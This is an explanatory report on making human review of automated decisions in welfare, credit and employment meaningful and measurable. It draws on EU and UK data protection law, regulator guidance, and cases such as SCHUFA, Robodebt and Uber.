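# Making human review of automated decisions testable

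## What human review of an automated decision is meant to do

An *automated decision* is an outcome about a person that a computer system produces or proposes by evaluating data about them. In human review, a person examines that decision. Automated decisions are common in welfare, lending, insurance, recruitment and policing, and the software can be a machine-learning model or something much simpler. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, lists their advantages as speed, consistency and the ability to handle large volumes, but warns that an error such as out-of-date data can quickly affect large numbers of people.

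Policymakers have often responded to that risk by requiring a person to take part. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that all of them rely on the unexamined assumption that people can do the overseeing. Whether they can depends a good deal on ordinary working conditions: how many cases arrive, how long the reviewer has for each, what the file contains, and what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the computer.

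### From data to effect

An invented benefits agency will serve as a recurring example. Its system proposes 1,200 payment suspensions each working day, and a person must review each one before it takes effect. A careful review takes 12 minutes, and each reviewer has 360 minutes a day for reviews.

Suppose the system compares the income each claimant has declared with the wages employers have reported, and turns the comparison into a score. If the score passes a threshold that someone set months ago, the system proposes suspending the claimant's payments. The proposal joins a queue, and a reviewer approves or changes it. The agency doesn't stop the payments until the reviewer has decided.

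Each step can go wrong. The wage record may be old, or may belong to another person with a similar name. The score may rest on a pattern that holds for most claimants but not for this one; the ICO points out that what is representative of a population need not be true of an individual. The threshold may be too low. And because the system treats everyone alike, one batch of outdated wage records could put a few hundred wrong proposals into the queue on the same morning, each looking as well founded as the rest.

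By the time a case reaches the reviewer, the system has already judged which data is relevant and drawn inferences from it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes the output on the screen as the end of a chain of these intermediate steps. The reviewer can re-examine the steps only if the file shows them.

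The reviewer also sees only the claimants the system has flagged. Review at the agency can therefore prevent a wrongful suspension, but it cannot catch an overpayment the system missed.

### Before the decision or after the objection

*Human involvement* is a person's part in taking a decision, before the agency applies it. A *solely automated decision* is one taken without meaningful human involvement, and special legal limits or safeguards apply to it if its effects are significant. *Human intervention* is a person's review of a solely automated decision after the system has made it, at the request of the person affected. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explicitly tells organisations not to confuse human involvement with human intervention. That guidance is still a draft, and the regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), listed its guidance on AI and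 automated decisions as forthcoming as late as November 2026, so details may change.

According to the ICO's guide to the UK's main data protection law, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement counts only if it happens before the organisation applies the decision and while the outcome can still change. Designing the system does not count, because that happens long before anyone's case exists. Neither does entering the data, nor occasional spot-checking, which leaves some people's decisions unchecked.

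If a reviewer examines a proposed suspension before it takes effect, the claimant's payments continue while the case waits, and the claimant may never learn that the system got it wrong. If the review comes afterwards, the payments have already stopped. Uber drivers were in that position when the company's systems automatically deactivated their accounts and their income through Uber stopped. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for this, as the European Data Protection Board reported in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed, and it says that people now take part in such decisions and that drivers can challenge them, according to Biçer (2026) in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*.

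Review after the fact also depends on the claimant, who has to notice the suspension, know that a review is available and ask for it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that people may stay silent because they do not know the procedure or fear that complaining will count against them. A small number of objections is therefore poor evidence that the decisions were right.

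The reviewer who works through the queue usually has only the agency's file. The reviewer who later answers an objection also has the claimant's account, perhaps with a payslip or a letter from an employer, and the ICO expects that reviewer to consider such evidence together with the data the system used. Some errors can't be detected without the claimant's account, so the second review is still needed even when the first is done well.

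Agencies sometimes use a third kind of review, checking a sample of finished decisions for mistakes. This can reveal a fault in the system that nobody reading single cases would spot, but it does little for the individual claimant. As the EDPS observes, the harm may already have occurred by the time the sample is reviewed, and people outside the sample get no correction from it.

The UK rules grant a right to human intervention only for solely automated decisions, and a decision with meaningful human involvement does not count as one. An agency that wrongly believes its reviewers are meaningfully involved may therefore offer claimants neither a real review before the decision nor the right to human intervention after it.

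### What the reviewer should add

The most obvious purpose of human review is to correct errors. The reviewer at the benefits agency opens the file, sees that the wages belong to a different person, and stops the suspension. To do this, the reviewer needs a file that shows the error, enough time to find it, and the power to change the outcome. Reviewers who can only send a comment to another department may be useful, but they cannot correct errors themselves.

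Review should also bring in facts that the system lacks. A claimant's income may have jumped because an employer paid six months of arrears at once, in which case the wage record is accurate but the inference from it is wrong. The EDPS gives a similar welfare example, in which income records conflict with declared income or a claimant's hardship is undocumented, and says that the system should alert a person to such cases and hand them over where necessary. It also warns that systems often fail to detect when a case lies outside what they handle well. The agency's reviewer then has to find the unusual case among hundreds that resemble it.

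A third purpose of human review is to make a person responsible for the decision. When an agency stops someone's income, it seems right that a person should have made that choice and be able to explain it. This purpose is hard to reconcile with the other two, because a reviewer can be held responsible without ever having had the means to exercise that responsibility. The EDPS warns against using reviewers as scapegoats and cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame and the system's reputation survives. Green argues that oversight policies give a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies shirk accountability for the harm their algorithms do.

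So a worthless review can still produce a name on a form. Correcting errors and weighing missing facts takes work, and the form looks the same whether or not the reviewer did it.

### Why the presence of a reviewer proves little

*Rubber-stamping* is approving the system's output without considering whether it is right. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports on employers' use of automated recruitment tools, shows how it can happen unintentionally. The evidence the ICO saw indicated that the tools were often making the decisions in practice. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, since a hiring manager looked at the scores and picked the candidates. In the report's case study, a manager trained to review every score concentrates on the candidates marked green and rejects the red ones after a glance.

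That manager considered some candidates properly but only clicked through others, with the same dashboard and training throughout. A benefits reviewer could easily do the same, reading borderline proposals carefully and accepting those with the highest scores with little scrutiny. An average over all cases would hide this difference.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output despite reasons to doubt it. It overlaps with rubber-stamping, but it can also mislead a conscientious reviewer. Someone who starts from a proposed suspension may read the file for evidence that supports it and never look for the arrears payment. According to the EDPS, if the operator accepts an output mainly because the system produced it, the process is in effect automated.

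Volume makes both worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that having a person take part in each decision is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and that it degrades into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concerns people who supervise AI agents, not people who decide on benefits, but it describes an effect that should be familiar to anyone who has worked through a long queue. Repeated requests for approval wear down attention until people approve by reflex. It adds that this can go unnoticed for a long time before a failure reveals it.

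Human review can also fail because of the conditions reviewers work under. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax office income data with what welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices for the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. In Poland, advisers at public employment offices had the authority to override a system that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. In practice, that authority was limited by excessive workloads, too little training and a lack of clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

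### Words for measuring a review

At the end of a day, the benefits agency's log might show 1,200 approvals, each with a reviewer's name. The log would look the same whether the reviewers checked every case carefully and the system had made no mistakes, or they simply clicked "approve" without checking. Distinguishing the two requires more information and a few terms to describe it.

*Queue depth* is the number of cases waiting for review at a given moment. *Review capacity* is the number of cases that the available reviewers can examine at the required depth in a given period. One reviewer at the agency, with 360 minutes a day and 12 minutes for each case, can review 30 cases a day. *Review time* is the time a reviewer actively spends on one case. If a suspension waits in the queue for two days and a reviewer then spends forty seconds on it, its review time is forty seconds.

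These terms describe what goes into review. The easiest result to measure is the *override rate*, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change. If reviewers change 24 of the day's 1,200 proposals, the override rate is 2 per cent. That rate could reflect excellent or poor review. The reviewers found every error if the system was wrong in exactly those 24 cases. But if it was wrong in 120 cases, including those 24, they missed 96 errors, and 96 claimants lost their payments by mistake.

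The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers change. It distinguishes these possibilities because it is 100 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. The *false override rate*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers change, is also needed because a reviewer who reversed every output would have a perfect catch rate. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* cautions that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, and calls for qualitative reviews of cases alongside the numbers.

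The catch rate is harder to measure because the agency doesn't know in advance which of its proposals are wrong. It can use *seeded cases*, which are test cases with known errors, placed among real cases to see whether reviewers notice them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes seeded faults for people who check the work of AI systems in software security, along with measures of queue depth, median review time, and the override rate compared with the machine's measured error rate. It also argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing, even if the official process describes the work as review, and this applies equally to benefit claims.

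### Three separate questions

Before the first case arrives, the agency can check whether its plan gives reviewers the capacity, information and authority they need for the review to work. A handful of reviewers handling 1,200 proposals a day would have too little time for each one, however conscientious they were.

Good conditions make a careful review possible but do not guarantee one. A reviewer who has 12 minutes for a case may spend only one, or may spend all 12 and still accept the system's mistake. Only evidence of what reviewers did, especially which wrong proposals they caught or let through, can show whether review works.

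The third question is whether anyone outside the agency checks. An agency may never ask itself the first two questions, or may not disclose the answers. A regulator, auditor or court can ask them instead if it has the power and the will to do so, and if there is evidence to examine. In 2025, the EDPS wrote of an urgent need for standard frameworks and metrics for assessing how well human oversight performs. Without them, an inspector at the benefits agency depends heavily on the records the agency chose to keep.

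## Deciding whether the law treats a decision as solely automated

The benefits agency has to know which legal rules apply before it can tell how much its review must achieve. Under both EU and UK data protection law, the special rules on solely automated decisions apply only if there is a decision about a person, it has a legal or similarly significant effect on that person, and no one took a meaningful part in it.

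In the EU, Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision of this kind. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats the article as a prohibition, so an organisation that makes such a decision without an exception breaks the law even if nobody invokes the right. The UK inherited the same text and then replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, its Articles 22A to 22D have allowed most solely automated decisions, provided that the organisation offers certain safeguards.

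### Is there a decision?

The word "decision" has a very broad meaning in EU law. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) explained why in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice to the Dutch government on software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for checking. The authority interprets the word to cover any choice by a computer system that has consequences for an individual, whether or not a formal letter follows. It adds that "act" or "choice" would have suited Dutch readers better, because Dutch administrative law uses the word for "decision" much more narrowly.

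The ICO also defines a decision broadly, as any conclusion or outcome that follows consideration or analysis and may influence actions or engage a person's rights. But it excludes cases where software only applies a simple rule that a person has already set. For example, if a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts and its system rejects the others, the business made that decision. The exclusion doesn't cover a lettings platform that blocks a lease after weighing someone's letting history, payment behaviour and ratings from past landlords, because the outcome depends on a judgement about that person.

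The benefits agency's threshold is also a rule that someone set in advance, but the score compared with it is still an evaluation of the claimant, so the proposed suspension is more like the blocked lease than the rejected card. A rule that ended a payment on a child's nineteenth birthday would be a harder case. The ICO's reasoning about payment cards suggests that a person made that decision when writing the rule, but the Dutch authority treats a tax assessment that a computer produces straight from the taxpayer's return as an automated decision with legal effect. The same simple program could therefore fall under the special rules in the Netherlands but not in the UK.

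*Profiling* also matters in both systems. It is automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability, health or behaviour. Whether a rule involves profiling depends on its purpose as well as its content. In the Dutch authority's example, software profiles people if it selects everyone above a certain amount because such people tend to pose a risk, but not if it selects them because the law sets a different rate above that amount.

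### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks. When an applicant's score was poor, the bank employee almost always refused the loan. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that the score itself could be a solely automated decision, even though an employee then decided whether to lend.

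*Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) describes how the Court applied the three conditions of Article 22(1), all of which must be met. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's ability to pay. SCHUFA produced that result solely by automated means, even though a bank employee received it afterwards. The result had a significant effect because it largely determined whether the bank would lend.

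The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to a solely automated decision have a right to meaningful information about its logic. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the duty to provide that information would fall on the bank, which would not have it, rather than on SCHUFA. An organisation could then avoid the rules by splitting the work between two companies.

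Suppose another public body calculated the scores for the benefits agency, and the agency's reviewers suspended payments to almost everyone above the threshold. The other body might then already have taken the decisions in the Court's sense, even though a reviewer's name was on each file. The agency in the running example calculates its own scores, so this gap does not arise. It still has to ask how far the score determines what its reviewers do, which Çapkurt regards as the main lesson of the judgment.

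A high rate of agreement with the system can't settle on its own whether a decision is solely automated, since the system may be right. The Court did not have to look further, because the referring German court had already described how strongly the banks relied on the score.

### Is the effect significant?

A legal effect is a change in someone's legal rights or status. Refusing a benefit or a visa, setting a tax bill and issuing a fine all have legal effects. Suspending benefit payments clearly does too.

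A "similarly significant" effect is harder to define. The ICO tells organisations to consider a person's finances, work, health, education, housing, access to services and reputation, as well as effects on behaviour and choices. A video service that recommends the next film will not normally have such an effect, but an online game probably will if it profiles children as they play and uses the results to keep them playing. The EU guidelines on automated decisions, which the data protection authorities last revised in February 2018, also cover how long an effect lasts and whether it could exclude people or discriminate against them.

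The same decision may matter a great deal to one person and hardly at all to another. An organisation with thousands of customers may have no way of knowing which of them a decision affects greatly, so the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can confidently separate the two groups.

The effect need not be harmful. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens bases this on the Amsterdam court of appeal's 2023 rulings on Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. The test is whether that kind of decision can affect people significantly, even if it did not turn out badly for the person in question. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* takes a similar approach in its general rule, which covers any legal effect, whereas its separate rule for law enforcement covers only adverse ones.

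### When the computer only chooses whom to check

Many public bodies use software at an earlier stage than the benefits agency does. Their software selects files for an official to look at but does not propose an outcome. No person takes part in the selection, so whether Article 22 applies depends on how selection affects the person concerned.

This question alarmed the Dutch government in 2024. In March, the state's lawyers advised that selecting people for an extra check based on a profile was probably a solely automated decision with a significant effect. No Dutch statute specifically authorised such selection, so if the lawyers were right, as Çapkurt points out, every use of risk profiling by Dutch public bodies was unlawful.

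In October the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepted that the selection is a decision and that the tax office bases it on profiling. The software might, for example, send the returns of first-time home owners to an official because such people often make mistakes. It also profiles the returns it lets through, and rates them as low risk. But the authority thinks that a foreseeable, ordinary check doesn't normally affect anyone significantly, even if the taxpayer has to answer more questions, wait longer for the result, or face a greater chance that the tax office will find a mistake to their disadvantage.

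The effect can become significant if the selection has further consequences. The authority's examples include an unannounced home visit that results purely from automated selection, and a risk label that one public body automatically shares with others. The authority is also concerned that individually routine checks may significantly affect a taxpayer if a flag in one year leads to a flag in the next, with a full examination each time. The same applies if certain groups face a substantially higher chance of corrections and investigations year after year.

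On this basis the authority allows public bodies to use automated risk selection without a specific statute if they meet five conditions:

- They have examined the risk of discrimination and dealt with it beforehand.
- They check periodically whether discrimination occurs all the same.
- The selection has consequences for a person only after meaningful human involvement.
- The risk label has no other significant effects that follow automatically.
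- The person can find out about the selection.

The Dutch cabinet adopted this position in December 2024. Çapkurt is unconvinced, because checks for discrimination and openness towards citizens, though important duties, have no bearing on whether a decision is solely automated. A thorough impact assessment does not change who or what made the decision. She also doubts that an extra investigation is insignificant merely because citizens should expect one from time to time. She thinks Article 22 probably applies if a profile alone determines who is investigated.

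Her objection to the list seems right, because the list mixes the conditions for staying outside Article 22 with the conditions for processing data properly. It is less clear whether a routine check is significant, and the court rulings the authority cites do not settle the question. The authority also said it had not investigated what Dutch public bodies do in practice, so its advice does not certify any particular system.

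From April to August 2023, Amsterdam tested an algorithm called Slimme Check ("Smart Check") on 1,582 applications for social assistance, and the algorithm marked 408 of them as worth investigating. Staff then went through a checklist of six questions, such as whether the three most important pieces of data behind the score clearly pointed to an irregularity, before deciding whether to send the file to an enforcement specialist. Çapkurt thinks that Article 22 probably did not apply, because the staff had room for judgement and the score was not their only reason to investigate. The algorithm selected cases more effectively than the manual process had, but Amsterdam did not adopt it because the city could not rule out bias.

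### Was a person meaningfully involved?

The agency's proposals are decisions, and stopping someone's income is significant. Its legal position therefore depends on its reviewers.

The GDPR does not define the human reviewer's role, but the 2018 guidelines do. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement or making it a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

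The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens goes further and expects the official to know how the selection rule or algorithm works and how it shapes the final decision. If the official lacks this knowledge and the computer in effect decides, the authority regards the decision as solely automated. Çapkurt replies that Article 22 sets no standard of knowledge and that its purpose is to prevent decisions that rest only on the score.

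She has the better reading of the article, but what an official knows is still useful evidence. If the software picked a return because first-time home owners often make mistakes, an official who doesn't know that can't check whether this home owner made one. The authority expects a manual check to include at least that, and it is a practical test for other organisations too. At the benefits agency, the reviewer would have to find out whether the wage record belongs to the claimant and whether the claimant earned the income it shows in that period.

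In the UK, Article 22A provides that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 turns this phrase into five criteria. The person involved should:

- assess and review the decision at an appropriate point, so that the review has an actual impact on the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
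- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the ICO expects the reviewer to apply it to every decision, so it rejects occasional spot checks. If the agency reviewed 60 of its 1,200 daily proposals, the other 1,140 decisions would be solely automated, however good the 60 reviews were. A single process can therefore produce both kinds of decision on the same day. A reviewer who studies the borderline cases and clicks through the rest is meaningfully involved only in the borderline ones.

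The rule that review must come before the decision takes effect is equally strict. The ICO gives the example of a bank that uses customer profiles to set credit limits in real time and has staff look at a case only if the customer complains. Those decisions remain solely automated, even if staff handle complaints well.

Profiling makes the test harder to pass. Article 22A requires anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The ICO says profiles are often so complex that a reviewer can't fully explain or challenge the result. A reviewer can compare two income figures without much help, but if the agency's score also drew on the claimant's past behaviour and on patterns among other claimants, the reviewer would need an explanation of what had raised it.

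Another part of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* helps clarify how demanding the word "meaningful" is. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An unused "reject" button could be enough to avoid that label. Parliament used different wording for benefits agencies, banks and employers, so a mere opportunity to intervene should not be enough for them.

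Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse an output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. These duties still apply when a person is meaningfully involved in each decision. An agency that uses high-risk AI therefore needs good review to comply with the AI Act, as well as to keep its decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

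On 13 May 2026, EU governments confirmed a compromise on amending the Act, as Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reported. The EU adopted it on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. These high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, on 2 August 2028.

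### What follows in the EU

If reviewers are meaningfully involved, Article 22 does not apply, although the rest of the GDPR does. If they are not, the organisation needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2): the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by a law that protects the person's rights and interests, or is based on the person's explicit consent.

A benefits agency will usually have to rely on a law that permits solely automated decisions. The Netherlands has a general exception for public bodies, which its legislature intended for decisions where a person would add little, such as awarding child benefit. The exception does not cover decisions based on profiling. A Dutch agency that suspended payments because of a risk score would therefore need either a specific statute or meaningful human review of each suspension.

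Even where the exception applies, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sees a defect in the Dutch act, which leaves each public body to devise its own protective measures although the GDPR requires the law to make those measures binding. The authority thinks general administrative law can often fill this gap. That law normally lets people respond before a public body decides against them, which rules out full automation because software can't predict whether someone will respond or what they will say.

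Purely financial decisions are exempt from that duty if the public body can completely undo the harm of a mistake later. The authority therefore wants the software to detect cases where the public body could not do so. If a large, unexpected bill might force someone to do something irreversible, the system should hand the case to an official before the bill goes out. A claimant who loses rent money for two months could be in the same position.

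Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would have altered the article's structure. The member states resisted, and the digital rights network EDRi welcomed their first compromise draft because it appeared to drop this change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). In April the Council of the EU's explanatory note on the second draft, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the prohibition and its limited exceptions would stay.

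The April draft would make the contract exception easier to use by letting an automated decision count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help a bank that wants to automate loan decisions, but not a benefits agency, which has no contract with its claimants. The draft would not change the test for meaningful involvement.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, notes that negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed on its own position. White does not mention Article 22, and the proposed wording may have changed since April. The existing article applies in the meantime.

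### What follows in the UK

A UK agency may usually keep making decisions in which its reviewers are not meaningfully involved, but Article 22C requires it to tell people about those decisions, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention.

Article 22B makes two exceptions to this permission. One protects special category data, which includes information about health, ethnic origin and religion. An organisation may base a solely automated decision on such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. An agency that used medical records to decide on disability benefits would have to meet one of these conditions. If it did not, and its human review was only a formality, the decisions would be unlawful even if every claimant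 had received the safeguards.

The other exception concerns an organisation's legal ground for using data. UK law recognises certain public-interest purposes for which an organisation need not weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. The organisation may not rely on this ground for a significant, solely automated decision.

The detailed meaning of these articles is not settled while the ICO's guidance remains a draft. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. A statutory code of practice, which would carry more weight, is also planned. Shadow AI Watch, an anonymous website and so a weak authority, identifies the instrument requiring the ICO to prepare the code as SI 2026/425. An organisation designing a review now should expect to check it later against the final guidance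 and the code.

### Why it pays to claim involvement

Outside the special cases in Article 22B, a UK organisation can lawfully handle significant decisions either by paying reviewers to examine each case properly or by letting the system decide and providing the safeguards. Both cost more than having a few people approve everything and calling this meaningful involvement. An organisation that does this saves most of the cost of review and claims that it owes nobody the safeguards.

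The law firm Slaughter and May stresses that human involvement takes a decision outside the UK rules on solely automated decisions only if it is active and not tokenistic. But the organisation itself initially judges whether its reviewers meet that standard, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

An organisation can honestly misjudge whether a decision is solely automated, because a manager who sees a person at a screen may believe that the person is deciding. The employers who thought that their recruitment tools only supported decisions made this mistake. In its draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) refers to uncertainty about the scope of the rules and to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

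The claim that a decision is not solely automated matters more in the EU, because an organisation with no exception under Article 22(2) can't make solely automated decisions lawful by adding safeguards. It must either involve people meaningfully or stop. If it found that its reviewers were rubber-stamping decisions, it could have to shut down the whole process, so it has a strong reason not to look too closely.

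The person affected is badly placed to challenge the claim. Çapkurt observes that the Court of Justice could decide the SCHUFA case as it did because the bank had been open about refusing almost everyone with a poor score. Without that openness, she warns, neither the person concerned nor a court can easily establish how much the score mattered. An agency that stops a claimant's payments need not state in its letter whether a reviewer spent 12 minutes or four seconds on the file.

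An agency that doubts its own review can reduce the damage by giving claimants the safeguards anyway, such as information and a route to human intervention. Articles 22A to 22D don't prevent it from doing so when it isn't obliged to. If a regulator later concludes that the reviewers were not meaningfully involved, the claimants will at least have had the protection they were due. This precaution works in the UK except where Article 22B applies, but it would not help an EU agency that had no exception to rely on.

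### How little the texts say in numbers

The five criteria in the ICO's draft are all qualitative. They require "suitable" training and review at an "appropriate" point, but they don't set a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload or an expected override rate. Articles 22A to 22D and the Dutch advice contain no such figures either.

The examples leave just as much unspecified. To illustrate meaningful involvement, the ICO describes an HR manager who warns an employee about lateness after reviewing data from the clocking-in system. The ICO doesn't say how long the manager spent on the review, whether the manager asked the employee for an explanation, or how many other warnings were waiting. A manager with one warning to consider could easily do all that the criteria require. But the description would also fit a manager with 200 to consider in one afternoon, whose review probably would not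 be meaningful.

The phrase "almost all cases" comes closer to a quantity, but it describes only how often the banks followed SCHUFA's score on the facts before the Court. The Court did not set a percentage above which reliance becomes too strong.

The AI Act sets a minimum number of reviewers in one case. When a high-risk system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14(5) generally requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law may make exceptions for policing and border control. The article does not specify how long each reviewer must spend checking the match.

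Article 22D allows the UK Secretary of State to make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. The Secretary of State could use this power to exclude reviews that take less than a certain time, or reviews by someone who handles more than a certain number of cases a day. Unless ministers make such a rule, the agency has to choose its own limits and be ready to defend them.

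## Turning legal criteria into conditions that can be measured

The benefits agency has to set its own limits, and it can start from four requirements in the legal tests. Reviewers must have *authority* and *competence*, consider the *relevant data*, and be able to *influence* the outcome. A manager who wants to know whether yesterday's 1,200 reviews met these requirements can't look any of them up in a log.

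To make a word testable, the agency can specify a condition that must hold, an indicator of whether it does, the record that proves it, and a result that would count as failure. For "authority", the condition could be that every reviewer can stop a suspension without asking permission. The indicator would be the number of reviewers whose user accounts don't allow this, the record would be the payment system's list of permissions, and even one such reviewer would count as failure.

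The agency should decide what result would count as a failure before it sees any figures. If it learns that reviewers opened the wage record in 70 per cent of cases and only then asks whether that is enough, it will be tempted to say yes.

In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked the country's tax office about its selection software. The tax office uses more than 100 such tools and reported human involvement for over three quarters of them. The authority replied, in *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), that the tax office still had to assess whether this involvement was meaningful. The data protection impact assessment is an obvious place to record the answer. EU guidelines, restated by the Spanish authority (AEPD) in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, tell organisations to record there how far people take part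 and at what stage. The tax office had carried out an impact assessment for fewer than one in ten of its tools.

### Where the agency can find conditions

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. By "intervention" it mostly means human involvement before a decision. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), explains that the guidance covers the kind that keeps a decision outside Article 22. The guidance consists of examples and questions in four parts, and the consultation draft of March 2025, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), shows what they cover:

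- **People:** what reviewers can take into account that the software can't, and what they need to know.
- **Technology and design:** how the screen, and the amount and order of the data on it, affect their judgement.
- **Process:** when they review, how many cases they get, whether they can overrule the software, and what support they have.
- **Governance:** how the organisation trains reviewers, monitors the process and keeps responsibility for the outcome.

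The Dutch Data Protection Authority did not intend its draft as a checklist, because not every question suits every process. Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks regulation, writes in *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* that the final version "mandates" clear screens and "requires" manageable workloads. These verbs are too strong for a set of questions. The summary does indicate that the final text still covers workload, real power to override decisions, and the monitoring of override rates.

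The EDPS set a more demanding goal in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), the report that describes the Robodebt and Polish cases. It calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, though it doesn't offer this as a legal interpretation. Taken literally, this definition would exclude a careful reviewer who happened to see only correct decisions. It suits a whole process better than a single case. In May 2026 the EDPS also published a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). EU institutions can use it to assess themselves, but it is not a formal test of compliance.

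Neither regulator says how long a review should take. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks that human involvement becomes less meaningful as reviewers get less time, but that the ideal amount of time depends on the context. Its draft warns about daily minimums and commercial targets. The EDPS's 2025 report recommends sufficient time and stable, healthy and fair working conditions. Its checklist is more concrete and includes no other tasks during review, compulsory "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions, and a maximum workload for each shift, which the agency still has to work out.

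Time alone is not enough if reviewers have a reason not to look for errors. The Dutch draft describes an intermediary that handles claims for insurers and instructs its software designers and reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. The EDPS calls it a flawed assumption that reviewers will always have "fitting intentions". A savings target at the benefits agency could have the same effect as the intermediary's instruction, so anyone judging the review should ask to see the targets managers set.

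Ghanem's table of conditions for effective oversight is closest to the format the agency needs, because it gives each condition a requirement and an indicator. The conditions are competence, time, information, forming a judgement before seeing the system's output, vigilance, organisational independence and authority to halt the system. For time, the requirement is that reviewers have longer to decide than a competent reviewer needs. The indicators are queue depth and the median review time compared with the time allowed.

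Ghanem wrote the table for software security work and did not test it in an experiment, so the agency has to adapt it. For the agency, the window might be the two days before the next payment goes out. A 12-minute review fits into two days so easily that comparing the two would rarely reveal a problem. Queue depth is more informative, because all the other cases need the same reviewers in those two days. Organisational independence needs less adaptation. Ghanem's indicators for it, reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest, would show whether a reviewer reports to the manager who runs the scoring system.

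### Who may disagree, and at what cost

A reviewer's formal authority is easy to check. The EDPS wants the task description to state that reviewers can override the system, and the override button to be easy to reach on the screen. But a reviewer can have the authority and lack the means to use it. In one of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' examples, a manager receives an automatic email about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the alert belongs to someone else, but nobody has told the manager how to correct it in the system.

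The range of outcomes a reviewer can choose from also matters. The Dutch draft warns that software may offer only "yes" or "no" where an official could once find a tailored solution. A benefits reviewer who can only approve or reject a suspension can't postpone it for a week while the claimant looks for a payslip.

Some errors require more than overriding individual decisions. A reviewer who finds ten outdated wage records in one morning can override those ten suspensions, but colleagues are probably approving others based on the same batch. The EDPS therefore recommends giving reviewers a formal right to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. Ghanem suggests timing a halt in an exercise. The agency could run one twice a year and count it as a failure if suspensions continue after a reviewer has raised the alarm.

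The personal risk of disagreeing is harder to see. Advisers at the Polish employment offices rarely overruled the system. Their handbook stated that it recorded every change they made, including corrections of data. According to research cited by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a trainer who had helped to design the system warned staff not to correct its classifications because "the Ministry will check it" and they would have to explain themselves.

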